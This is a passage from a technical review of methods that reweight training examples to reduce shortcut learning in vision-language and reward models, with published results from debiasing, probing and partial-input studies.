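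By that standard, the gains from proxies are smaller. RUBi gained nothing on "other" questions. The learned mixture scored 45.58% on them without the entropy penalty and 46.97% with it, two to three points above Teney and colleagues' ordinary model, although its overall gains were 9.5 and 12.9 points. Liang and colleagues' reweighting reached 87.33% on yes/no questions, only four points above random guessing with inverted frequencies. This strengthens the suspicion that part of its gain came from favouring rare training answers.

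The transfer tests of the shortcut-aware loss are less open to this objection. Li and colleagues tested the same trained model on familiar and unfamiliar data. A model that had reversed its text patterns would have done badly on the familiar data, but accuracy there barely fell. Some overcorrection could still have helped on one pair of datasets, POVID and RLHF-V, because the preferred answers tend to be shorter in POVID and longer in RLHF-V.

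### Gains from random image regions

Another group of methods trains a model to base its answers on the image regions that people consider relevant. Two of these methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. The UpDn model without either method scored 40.1%.

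| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The versions trained on relevant regions and the others were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by disturbing the model's fit to the training data, so that it loses its learned bias toward common answers.

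They tested this explanation with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. The penalty contains no information about images or shortcuts. It raised test accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples.

Training on relevant regions had some effect on which regions the models used. When HINT was trained this way, the most influential region was among the three most relevant in 29.8% of correct answers, a higher share than when it was trained on irrelevant or random regions. But this did not make the answers more accurate. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) attribute part of these methods' disappointing record to the tests. The image features given to the models often lack the object in question, so the models have nothing relevant to use. Reich and Schultz found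 the methods much more effective after correcting for this.

Shrestha and colleagues did not test proxy weighting, but their result shows why it needs a similar control. The shuffled weights suggested earlier would serve the same purpose as the random regions. In Li and colleagues' study, in-distribution accuracy fell only slightly, which makes a general loss of fit a less likely explanation for the gains but doesn't rule it out.

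### Bias inside debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined the internal representations of debiased models. BERT converts a premise and hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers from which a final layer predicts the label. Mendelson and Belinkov removed the final layer and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from the vector whether the pair has a property associated with a bias, such as every word of the hypothesis also occurring in the premise. Half of the probe's examples had the property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

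A probe can reach high accuracy by learning slowly from many examples, so they also measured how easily it learns. The probe trains on a first portion of the data and predicts the labels of the next portion, then trains on both and predicts the one after that. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to record the correct labels. Compression is the number of bits needed without the vectors, which is one per label here, divided by the number needed with them. A compression of 3.2 corresponds to 0.31 bits per label, and 4.8 to 0.21.

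The table gives results, averaged over five runs, for models trained on MultiNLI. The last column shows accuracy on the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | 59.7 | |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4 | |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, word-overlap proxy | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
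| Debiased focal loss, word-overlap proxy | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, small language model as proxy | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Ordinary training already makes word overlap easier to extract, and debiasing makes it even easier. Raising γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, increased compression further. The effect was smaller on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where compression for negative words such as "not" rose from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

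Compression and accuracy on shifted data were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, at -0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the figures are imprecise. A few methods also improved accuracy on HANS without making the bias easier to extract. On SNLI, for example, confidence regularisation lowered compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2.

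A model can encode a bias without using it because a probe and the model's final layer can use different parts of the same vector. Suppose the vector has two numbers, one for word overlap and one for whether the premise supports the hypothesis. If the final layer uses only the second, a probe can still recover the overlap perfectly, but changing the overlap number would not change the prediction.

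The information may even help the model avoid the bias. Reweighting emphasises pairs in which words overlap but there is no entailment, and a model may need to detect overlap to treat these pairs differently. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that easier extraction is not necessarily bad. However, further training on biased data might bring the bias back just by changing how the final layer uses the feature. For a reward model, a probe that detects answer length would not show that longer answers get higher scores. A better test would change an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

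### When a partial-input model fails

A text-only proxy can miss shortcuts that depend on both inputs. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain a trivial shortcut even when every partial-input model fails on it. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each entailment example. When the premise contained the word A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Other premise words gave B, D and F different meanings, so neither code word revealed the label alone. A model given both sentences could classify every example correctly from the two code words, without understanding either sentence.

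SNLI contains a natural case. A BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis classified 70.1% of the examples correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so one extra word reduced its errors by 15%. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A camera has nothing to do with crying, but people in the training captions often smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly chose "contradiction".

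A high proxy loss therefore does not prove that a pair teaches the model to judge answers against the image. Suppose the preferred answer always names the largest object in the picture, whatever the question. A text-only proxy can't learn this rule, so its loss stays at 0.69. Once the main model has learned the rule and ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3, the SFC is 0.93. The shortcut-aware loss would then give high weights to pairs that the main model solves with a shortcut.

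### When a partial-input model succeeds

A successful partial-input model proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the context, which the partial-input model does not see, so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise put the girl in a green field and the new one put her in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

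They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. RoBERTa, trained normally on the full input, was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and 76% of those from the other task. A model that relied only on the unchanged part would have got nearly all of them wrong, so RoBERTa did use the premise. But the shortcut still influenced some of its answers. RoBERTa had scored 91% on the original SNLI test set, and it was right on only 42% of the examples edited from neutral to entailment.

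Whether a model relies on the shortcut also depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of the input with the corresponding part of a random example and counted how often the prediction changed. They tested only cases where the model had originally predicted that the two parts were related, so the prediction should nearly always change. In MultiNLI, replacing the premise changed between 47% and 82% of predictions, depending on the model. In the reading test SQuAD 2.0, where partial-input models also do well, at least 97% changed.

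The results with images varied as much. On VQA v2, replacing the image changed 65.1% of the answers from BLIP, a vision-language model, while replacing the question changed 89.6%. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two images is true, replacing the images changed 95.9%. Some of the unchanged VQA answers were legitimate, as the old answer was still correct in four of 25 image replacements checked.

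This test detects a model that ignores part of its input, but not one that combines the parts badly. As Elazar and colleagues note, a model that judges entailment by word overlap would pass easily, because two random sentences share few words. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that look for the error in an AI agent's record, uses a narrower test. It moves one misleading cue within the same record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

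The high accuracy of Li and colleagues' text-only models therefore does not show that their ordinary reward models ignored the images. The models trained with images still ranked 88.5% of the pairs correctly when the images were removed, which is stronger evidence. This test is imperfect because a model may behave unusually on inputs unlike any it was trained on. A pair that the proxy predicts correctly can also still help the main model learn about images. In the bus example, the picture is enough to rank all ten pairs correctly, including the nine that the text rule gets right, so giving those nine low weights reduces what the main model can learn from them.

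### Accuracy without images in 2026

Recent models still answer many visual questions without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and versions 2.5 and 3 of Google's Gemini Pro. The models could describe an image they had not been given and reason from that description. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was more than half its accuracy with them.

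That comparison includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that is right 40% of the time with the image and guesses without it would keep 25/40, or 63%, of its score. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy expected from guessing:

corrected retention = (accuracy without image - chance) / (accuracy with image - chance).

They applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, before any further training. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without them, and chance was 37.7%. The raw ratio is 40.9/49.3 = 0.83, and the corrected ratio is 3.2/11.6, or 0.27 from unrounded figures. MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, has almost the same raw ratio on its multiple-choice questions, but its corrected ratio is 13.4/20.5 = 0.65, so the image matters much less there.

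| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista, free answers | 50.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
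| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | -0.03 |

Without images, the model was no better than guessing on MMVP and MMStar, but it kept about three fifths of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse and on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. Correcting for chance also makes the estimates less certain when accuracy with images is close to chance. For example, the 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45.

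Gemma 3 and InternVL3-9B show a similar contrast. On free-answer questions from a common training set, Gemma 3 kept 73% of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B kept 48%. Both scored zero on a task built from pairs of images with the same question but different answers. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both images right, so it can't score by giving the same answer to both.

High retention shows only that a question can be answered without the image; a model may still use the image when it has one. For mathematics problems, the text may contain most of the information needed. Ye and colleagues tested more directly how a text shortcut affects learning from images. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to find a described point in a plot, such as the lowest, and read its coordinate. After 30 training steps, accuracy on new, more crowded plots had risen by 32 points on average.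 When the prompt also contained a caption that gave away the answer, the gain was only 12 points, with the same images, reward and amount of training. Training on grey canvases gave essentially no gain.

This supports the premise behind proxy weighting, that text can keep a model from learning to use the image it is given. Standard benchmarks can miss the resulting decline in visual ability. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with real images for 400 steps. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at locating named points on pairs of plots fell from 45.5% to 41%.

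### When images and sound disagree

Omni-modal models accept text, images and sound, and can use the picture to answer a question about the sound. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) tested for this with two videos for which the same question, such as whether a cello is playing, has different answers. It combined each video's picture with each soundtrack and measured how strongly the model favoured the first video's answer over the second's in each of the four combinations.

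Suppose this margin is 3 when both image and sound come from the first video, 1 when only one of them does, and -1 when neither does. Changing either the image or the sound then lowers the margin by 2, regardless of the other. The Shortcut Index is the size of the image's effect divided by the sum of the two effects, so here it is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. For a question about sound, the index should be zero.

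In the two model families that Ma and Lin tested, the image's share of the influence on answers to questions about sound was between 0.42 and 0.57 before any repair, so the image influenced these answers roughly as much as the sound did. On questions about the image, the image's share was between 0.71 and 0.80, where 1 would be ideal, so irrelevant sound had less influence than irrelevant images.

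Ma and Lin then tried six kinds of reinforcement learning, each for 1,000 steps. All six rewarded correct, well-formatted answers:

- Four added a reward from a judge model for the quality of the model's description of what it saw and heard. On the three with full results, the index changed by between -0.002 and +0.019, and the image's effect grew. The fourth was inconclusive.
- One added nothing else, and the index changed by +0.003.
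- One mixed in examples with swapped images and sound, which lowered the index by only 0.021.

The ordinary reward can't remove the shortcut because the image and sound in a real video usually support the same answer, so a model earns the same reward whichever it uses. The judge rewards did not correct this. One judge credited visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound.

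Supervised training on the swapped examples worked much better. Ma and Lin labelled each combination of image and soundtrack with the answer supported by whichever one the question was about. On new questions about sound, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22. When image and sound disagreed, the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 points. The same training on only the original videos reduced the index by about a third as much and did not make answers follow the sound more often.

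The swapped examples supply conflicts that real videos rarely contain, so the original videos would have offered few such examples to upweight. Even with the swapped examples, the image accounted for more than a fifth of the combined effect on answers about sound.

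## Risks of weights that no gradient corrects

The software computes a detached weight from loss values and multiplies the pair's loss by it. Training never tests whether giving that pair more influence improved the main model. Letting the gradient flow through the weight would not test this either, because that gradient only measures the effect on the training loss, which the shortcut also lowers. If the proxy fails on a pair for some reason other than lacking the image, the weight is wrong and training does not correct it.

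### Wrong labels

A wrong label usually contradicts the text pattern, so the proxy fails on it just as it does on a genuine counterexample. Suppose a text pattern agrees with the correct label in 95% of 1,000 pairs, and 5% of all labels are then flipped at random. About 48 of the 50 counterexamples keep their correct labels, and about 48 of the other 950 pairs get wrong ones, so half of the pairs that contradict the pattern are mislabelled. If the pattern is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 84%, so wrong labels do the most harm where the shortcut is strongest.

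The SFC reduces this problem only while the main model also gives the wrong label a low probability. It starts at about 1/2 and rises as the main model memorises the label. If the proxy's margin is -3, the SFC reaches 0.98 once the main model's margin is 3. The weighting therefore halves the pressure to memorise the label at first, but hardly reduces that pressure by the end.

Nam and colleagues point out that networks fit bias-conflicting images late in training, just as earlier research had found that they fit randomly labelled ones late. Because memorisation takes time, a single pass over the data gives some protection against it. But since networks fit both kinds of example late, a developer can't tell from a high early loss which kind caused it.

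Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice on images with wrong labels. Learning from Failure uses the same ratio as the SFC. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. To create the wrong labels, Ahn and Yun replaced a share of the labels with random ones, some of which happened to be correct. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which age is correlated with gender. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs.

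| Training data | Random labels | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Ahn and Yun's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 10% | 39.24 | 29.87 | 63.24 | 91.81 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting | 50% | 70.13 | 57.97 | 77.16 | 94.55 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 10% | 25.43 | 24.51 | 23.75 | 26.05 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting | 50% | 31.86 | 29.68 | 24.52 | 35.32 |
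| BAR | 10% | 54.37 | 53.62 | 55.67 | 62.30 |
| BFFHQ | 10% | 71.38 | 54.35 | 70.18 | 75.24 |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training in all six cases, though by less than a point in two of them. In the first row, about nine tenths of the images whose label contradicts their colour are mislabelled, so a proxy that relies on colour mostly gives extra weight to mislabelled images. Ahn and Yun chose every method's settings on validation data with the same biases and wrong labels, which may have hurt some methods. However, Learning from Failure also did worse than ordinary training when they used its published settings and added label noise.

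Their own method computes the weight without using the label. It first trains a biased model, using each image's loss to select those that are probably correctly labelled and follow the bias. It then samples images in proportion to the entropy of that model's predictions, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread across classes. The final model trains on these samples with generalised cross-entropy, which limits the influence of wrong labels. On Colored MNIST, the whole procedure took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

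The order of reweighting and noise removal matters. When Ahn and Yun ran noise-removal methods directly on the biased data, the methods discarded most of the wrong labels but also many valuable bias-conflicting images. The methods kept far more of these images when they had first been given 50 times the usual weight.

Entropy would not work as a weight with a text-only proxy. An image model's prediction for a digit in an unusual colour can have high entropy because the digit and the colour suggest different labels. A text-only proxy's input has no such conflict. If a text pattern predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, the proxy is equally confident about the 95 pairs in 100 that follow the pattern and the five that don't. All 100 pairs would get the same weight, so the pattern would still predict the label correctly 95% of the time after reweighting.

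For preference data, a simpler remedy is to check the pairs with a high proxy loss by hand. POVID probably has only about 80 such pairs. Li and colleagues did not test the shortcut-aware loss with added label noise.

### Proxies that are too strong

A proxy that trains on the same pairs for long enough can memorise the counterexamples to its own shortcut. Suppose it gives the correct label of a bias-conflicting pair a probability of 5% while the main model is undecided, so the SFC is 0.81. If the proxy then memorises the pair and reaches a margin of 5, the SFC drops to 0.01, and the pair that best counters the shortcut has almost no influence.

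Clark and colleagues warned in a footnote that the proxy should not overfit the training set it shares with the main model, but added that proxies are usually too simple to do so. Li and colleagues' proxy starts from the same eight-billion-parameter model as the main one, so it is not simple, but their single pass gives it little chance to memorise pairs. A developer who wants several passes could divide the data into five parts and score each part with a proxy trained on the other four. This would also give the proxy a head start, but would add about four passes' worth of proxy training.

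Utama and colleagues used a version of this idea that takes less compute. They trained a copy of the main model on a small sample, then used it to score the examples it had not seen. They based this on a test in which they added a code to 30% of the examples in MNLI and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples where the code matched the label and nearly 0% where it did not. On the real data, 2,000 examples and three passes were enough for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes were enough for Quora Question Pairs.

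The proxy was deliberately chosen to be overconfident. It had to be right on 60% to 70% of unseen examples, yet give more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. A proxy trained for one pass on 5,000 examples could not separate the examples well enough, because most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4. But when the proxy is overconfident, the weight 1 - p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label, almost deletes the examples it predicts correctly. If a proxy is right 65% of the time, and gives the correct label a probability of 95% when it is right and 5% when it is wrong, the 35% of examples it gets wrong receive 91% of the total weight.

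Small samples also make the proxy less reliable. Utama and colleagues trained ten proxies on different samples of MNLI, and their accuracy was stable, at 61% to 65%. They also saw one proxy that learned nothing and guessed at random. Such a failure is easy to detect from the proxy's accuracy but would not show in the main model's training loss.

Another way to keep a proxy from learning too much is to make it small. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, in a product of experts with proxies of various sizes. They examined 1,000 training examples that the smallest proxy, with 4.4 million parameters, got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of these, the proxy mistook the example for a contradiction and the example contained a negation. In another 43%, it mistook the example for entailment and the premise and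 hypothesis shared many words. The proxy had learned both of the best-known shortcuts in MNLI, though nobody had specified them.

The next table gives accuracy on MNLI and HANS. All but the last row are averages over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest proxy alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
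| Product with smallest proxy | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| Product with smallest proxy, plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| Product with 41-million-parameter proxy | 28 | 3 | 97 |

With the largest proxy, BERT-base did worse on MNLI than random guessing among the three labels. It had almost stopped predicting entailment for pairs with overlapping words. A strong proxy predicts most examples correctly and confidently, so the main model learns mostly from the few that the proxy gets wrong.

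The SFC would probably fail less badly here. If the proxy is as good as the main model on every pair, the weights are all equal and have no effect. The developer has trained a second model for no benefit, but the main model does not learn the reverse of the task. That risk returns if the proxy learns much faster than the main model, because the SFC is then low on most pairs.

### Proxies that are too weak

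If the proxy is instead too weak, it fails on pairs that follow the shortcut, so they keep high weights. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* reports that the ratio in Learning from Failure produced a more accurate main model when the proxy was trained on explicit bias labels than when it was trained as usual. Images that conflicted with the bias acted as noise that kept the usual proxy from learning the bias fully, even when they made up only 1% of the images.

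The remedy was to train several biased models beforehand, use them to identify images that were probably bias-conflicting, and remove those images from the proxy's training data. The proxy still scored the removed images so that the main model could train on them with the right weights. A developer could do the same with preference pairs that several briefly trained text-only models get wrong.

However, removing pairs from the proxy's training data would make the effects of label noise worse. Many of the removed pairs would have wrong labels, and a proxy that never trains on them would keep predicting those labels poorly. The pairs' weights would then rise towards 1 as the main model memorised them.

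### Valid evidence in the text

Some responses are bad regardless of the image, for example because they contradict themselves. A text-only proxy learns to recognise these flaws as well as the shortcuts, and the SFC doesn't distinguish between them.

The loss of signal is less permanent with the SFC than with 1 - p. The SFC returns to 1/2 once the main model recognises the bad response as well as the proxy does, whereas 1 - p stays low for as long as the proxy is confident. But if training makes only a single pass over the data, the main model may not reach that point before it has seen all the relevant pairs.

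On the reading test SQuAD, Sanh and colleagues found that training with the product of experts lowered BERT-base's F1 score from 88.7 to 83.1 on ordinary questions and raised it only from 54.0 to 54.9 on one adversarial set. Adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, brought the scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Because both scores improved, they suggest that the proxy had learned something useful that the main model should have kept. On HANS, by contrast, adding the ordinary loss erased much of the gain that the product of experts had made on pairs without entailment.

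The equivalent for the shortcut-aware loss would be to add 0.3 to every SFC. In the four invented pairs used earlier, this would reduce the ratio of the highest weight (0.91) to the lowest (0.07) from about 14 to about 3.3. It would also restore some of the shortcut's influence. In the bus dataset, the nine pairs that follow the text rule would have 78% of the total weight, up from 60%.

Utama and colleagues instead restored the lost examples gradually. During training, they made the proxy's probabilities, and therefore the weights, more and more equal. On Quora Question Pairs, reweighting had lowered the F1 score for questions with different meanings from 92.9 to 86.7, and this schedule raised it to 88.6. On PAWS, the set of similarly worded questions, reweighting had raised the corresponding score from 17.6 to 69.9, and the schedule lowered it to 61.8. When they continued the schedule until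 all weights were equal, the PAWS gain disappeared, because the main model learned the shortcut at the end of training after avoiding it for most of the run.

All of these adjustments set how much the main model learns of both valid text evidence and shortcuts, without separating the two. The right amount depends on data that is not used to compute the weights.

### Weights that drift

The shortcut-aware loss has no fixed objective because the two models change. These changes can also make the average SFC drift, which changes the size of the updates. AdamW, the optimiser that Li and colleagues use, almost completely cancels the effect of scaling the loss by a constant.

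Changes in the average weight during training have a small effect on the size of AdamW's updates. If the average weight is 0.5 in the first half of training and 0.8 in the second, and nothing else changes, the updates by the end are about 20% larger than they would have been with a constant weight. This happens because AdamW divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which at the usual settings covers all of a short run about equally. Dividing every SFC by the batch average would remove the drift. Li and colleagues do this in their theoretical argument but not in the loss they train with.

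A more serious risk is that the weights reinforce accidents of training. If the main model happens to fit a pair early, the SFC for that pair rises, and similar pairs gain influence. This could explain why results with the ratio vary more between runs. For both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 3.8 points with the ratio and 1.7 with (1 - p)^0.7, which depends only on the proxy. A developer who uses the ratio therefore needs several runs to judge how well it works.

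### Learning weights from trusted pairs

A weight can receive real feedback if the developer has a small set of trusted examples with correct labels and without the shortcut. Ren, Zeng and colleagues used such a set in *Learning to reweight examples for robust deep learning* (2018), which Ahn and Yun cite among the methods that need clean data. Each update has three stages:

1. Take a trial step on the training batch.
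2. Calculate how the loss on the trusted examples would change if each training example had slightly more weight in that step.
3. Give weight only to the examples that would lower the trusted loss, in proportion to how much they would lower it, and make the real update with these weights.

For a small step, the effect of one example is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on the trusted examples. The weight is therefore

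weight ∝ max(0, g_trusted · g_example).

The bus dataset shows what this feedback adds. If the main model's margin is the sum of two contributions of size 1, one from the rule about extra clauses and one from the picture, then the margin is 2 on pairs that follow the rule and 0 on counterexamples. Half of the pairs in the trusted set follow the rule. Flipping the label of a training pair that follows the rule makes its margin for the recorded label -2. The table compares the dot products with the SFC for a proxy whose margins are 2.2 and -2.2.

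| Training pair | Dot product | SFC |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule, correct label | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| Counterexample, correct label | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Follows the rule, flipped label | -0.10 | 0.52 |

The text contradicts the label equally in the last two rows, so a weight based only on the proxy would be the same for both. The SFC partly separates them. The trusted pairs separate them completely, giving the mislabelled pair no weight because learning it would make the model use the picture wrongly. The weights set by the trusted pairs also depend on what the main model has learned. When the main model is undecided, all correctly labelled pairs get equal weight, and counterexamples gain weight only once it starts to rely on the rule.

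Computing this feedback takes a lot of memory and time for a model with eight billion parameters. Before each real update, the software has to process the training batch and the trusted examples, then differentiate through the trial step. The trusted set must also be free of the shortcut. A random sample of POVID would not work, because the text alone predicts nearly all of its labels too, and the weights would then favour pairs that teach the shortcut.

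### Weights that follow the main model

Some methods measure the main model's behaviour instead of using trusted data. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a small classifier to predict from the main model's internal representation of an example whether the main model would get it right. If the classifier can predict success or failure without being given the task's labels, they assume that the main model is relying on a simple feature and reduce the example's weight.

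They tested this on social bias, for example in judging the sentiment of tweets written in two dialects of English. For each sentiment, they compared the share of tweets that the model recognised correctly in each dialect. With the language model DeBERTa, the gap between dialects fell from 0.270 to 0.243 without reducing accuracy. But the gap also fell, to 0.253, in a control where the classifier trained on random labels, so much of the small improvement may not have come from the information in the weights. When the classifier instead learned to predict the dialect, the gap fell to 0.177.

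The method also reduces the weight of samples on which the main model predictably fails, which may be the counterexamples it needs. Orgad and Belinkov tried reducing the weight only where the main model was right, but found this less effective.

*DynaCF* applies the idea to text reward models. Before training, it uses rules to create variants of each preferred response that keep the content but change the presentation, for instance by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. A variant must share at least 55% of its words or symbols with the original. The threshold is 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, where all numbers must also stay the same.

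At each training step, the current reward model scores the original pair and the pairs with edited responses. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = average change in margin + μ × share of variants that score below the rejected response,

where μ sets the size of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry loss on the original pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 - s).

Suppose the original margin is 1.2 and two variants have margins of 0.9 and -0.1. The average change is 0.8. One of the two variants scores below the rejected response, so with μ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.1. The sensitivity is the sum of the two, 0.9, and the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1. A pair whose margin stays the same under every edit keeps a weight of 1 if the variants still score above the rejected response. The first 5% of training uses no weights, and pairs without a valid variant keep full weight.

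The table compares this method with ordinary training for two sizes of the language model Qwen3, both trained on the preference dataset HelpSteer3. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, presentation predicts quality less reliably.

| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
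| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The only drop is 0.2 points, on easy pairs with the smaller model. The gains are largest on hard pairs, as one would expect if the reward model relied less on presentation. The gains are smaller with the larger model and almost vanish on RewardBench 2. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Scoring the variants increased the computation needed for training by about 12% to 13%.

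Training with outdated weights gave worse results than training without weights. When the smaller model used sensitivities computed once before training, its overall RM-Bench score was 66.4, compared with 69.0 for ordinary training. Computing them once after the initial unweighted steps gave 67.7. Updating them increasingly often raised the score to 70.6, 71.8 and 72.6, and updating them throughout gave 73.1. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities can't show which pairs will later lead it to learn them. A fixed text-only proxy is less prone to this problem because it measures a pattern in the data, which stays the same during training.

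The experiments also support keeping some weight on suspect pairs. As the minimum weight increased from a low value, accuracy first rose and then fell, so the reward model still learned something useful from the pairs that relied on presentation.

*DynaCF* computes its weights before each update and uses them to rescale the loss, so no gradient corrects them either. A gradient through the weights would train the model to depend on presentation, because raising a pair's sensitivity to presentation lowers its weight and therefore the weighted loss.

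The penalty for low-scoring variants applies whenever an edited response scores below the rejected one, even if the original response already scored below it. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore lose weight whether or not presentation is the cause. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also weakens the correction from genuine counterexamples, a correction that the SFC and other proxy weights are meant to strengthen.

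A multimodal version could replace the image instead of editing the response. If the margin hardly changed, the reward model would be judging the pair from the text, and the pair could get less weight. This would measure the reward model's use of the image without requiring a second model. But a response that contradicts itself should lose under any image, so the test would still fail to distinguish valid text evidence from a shortcut.
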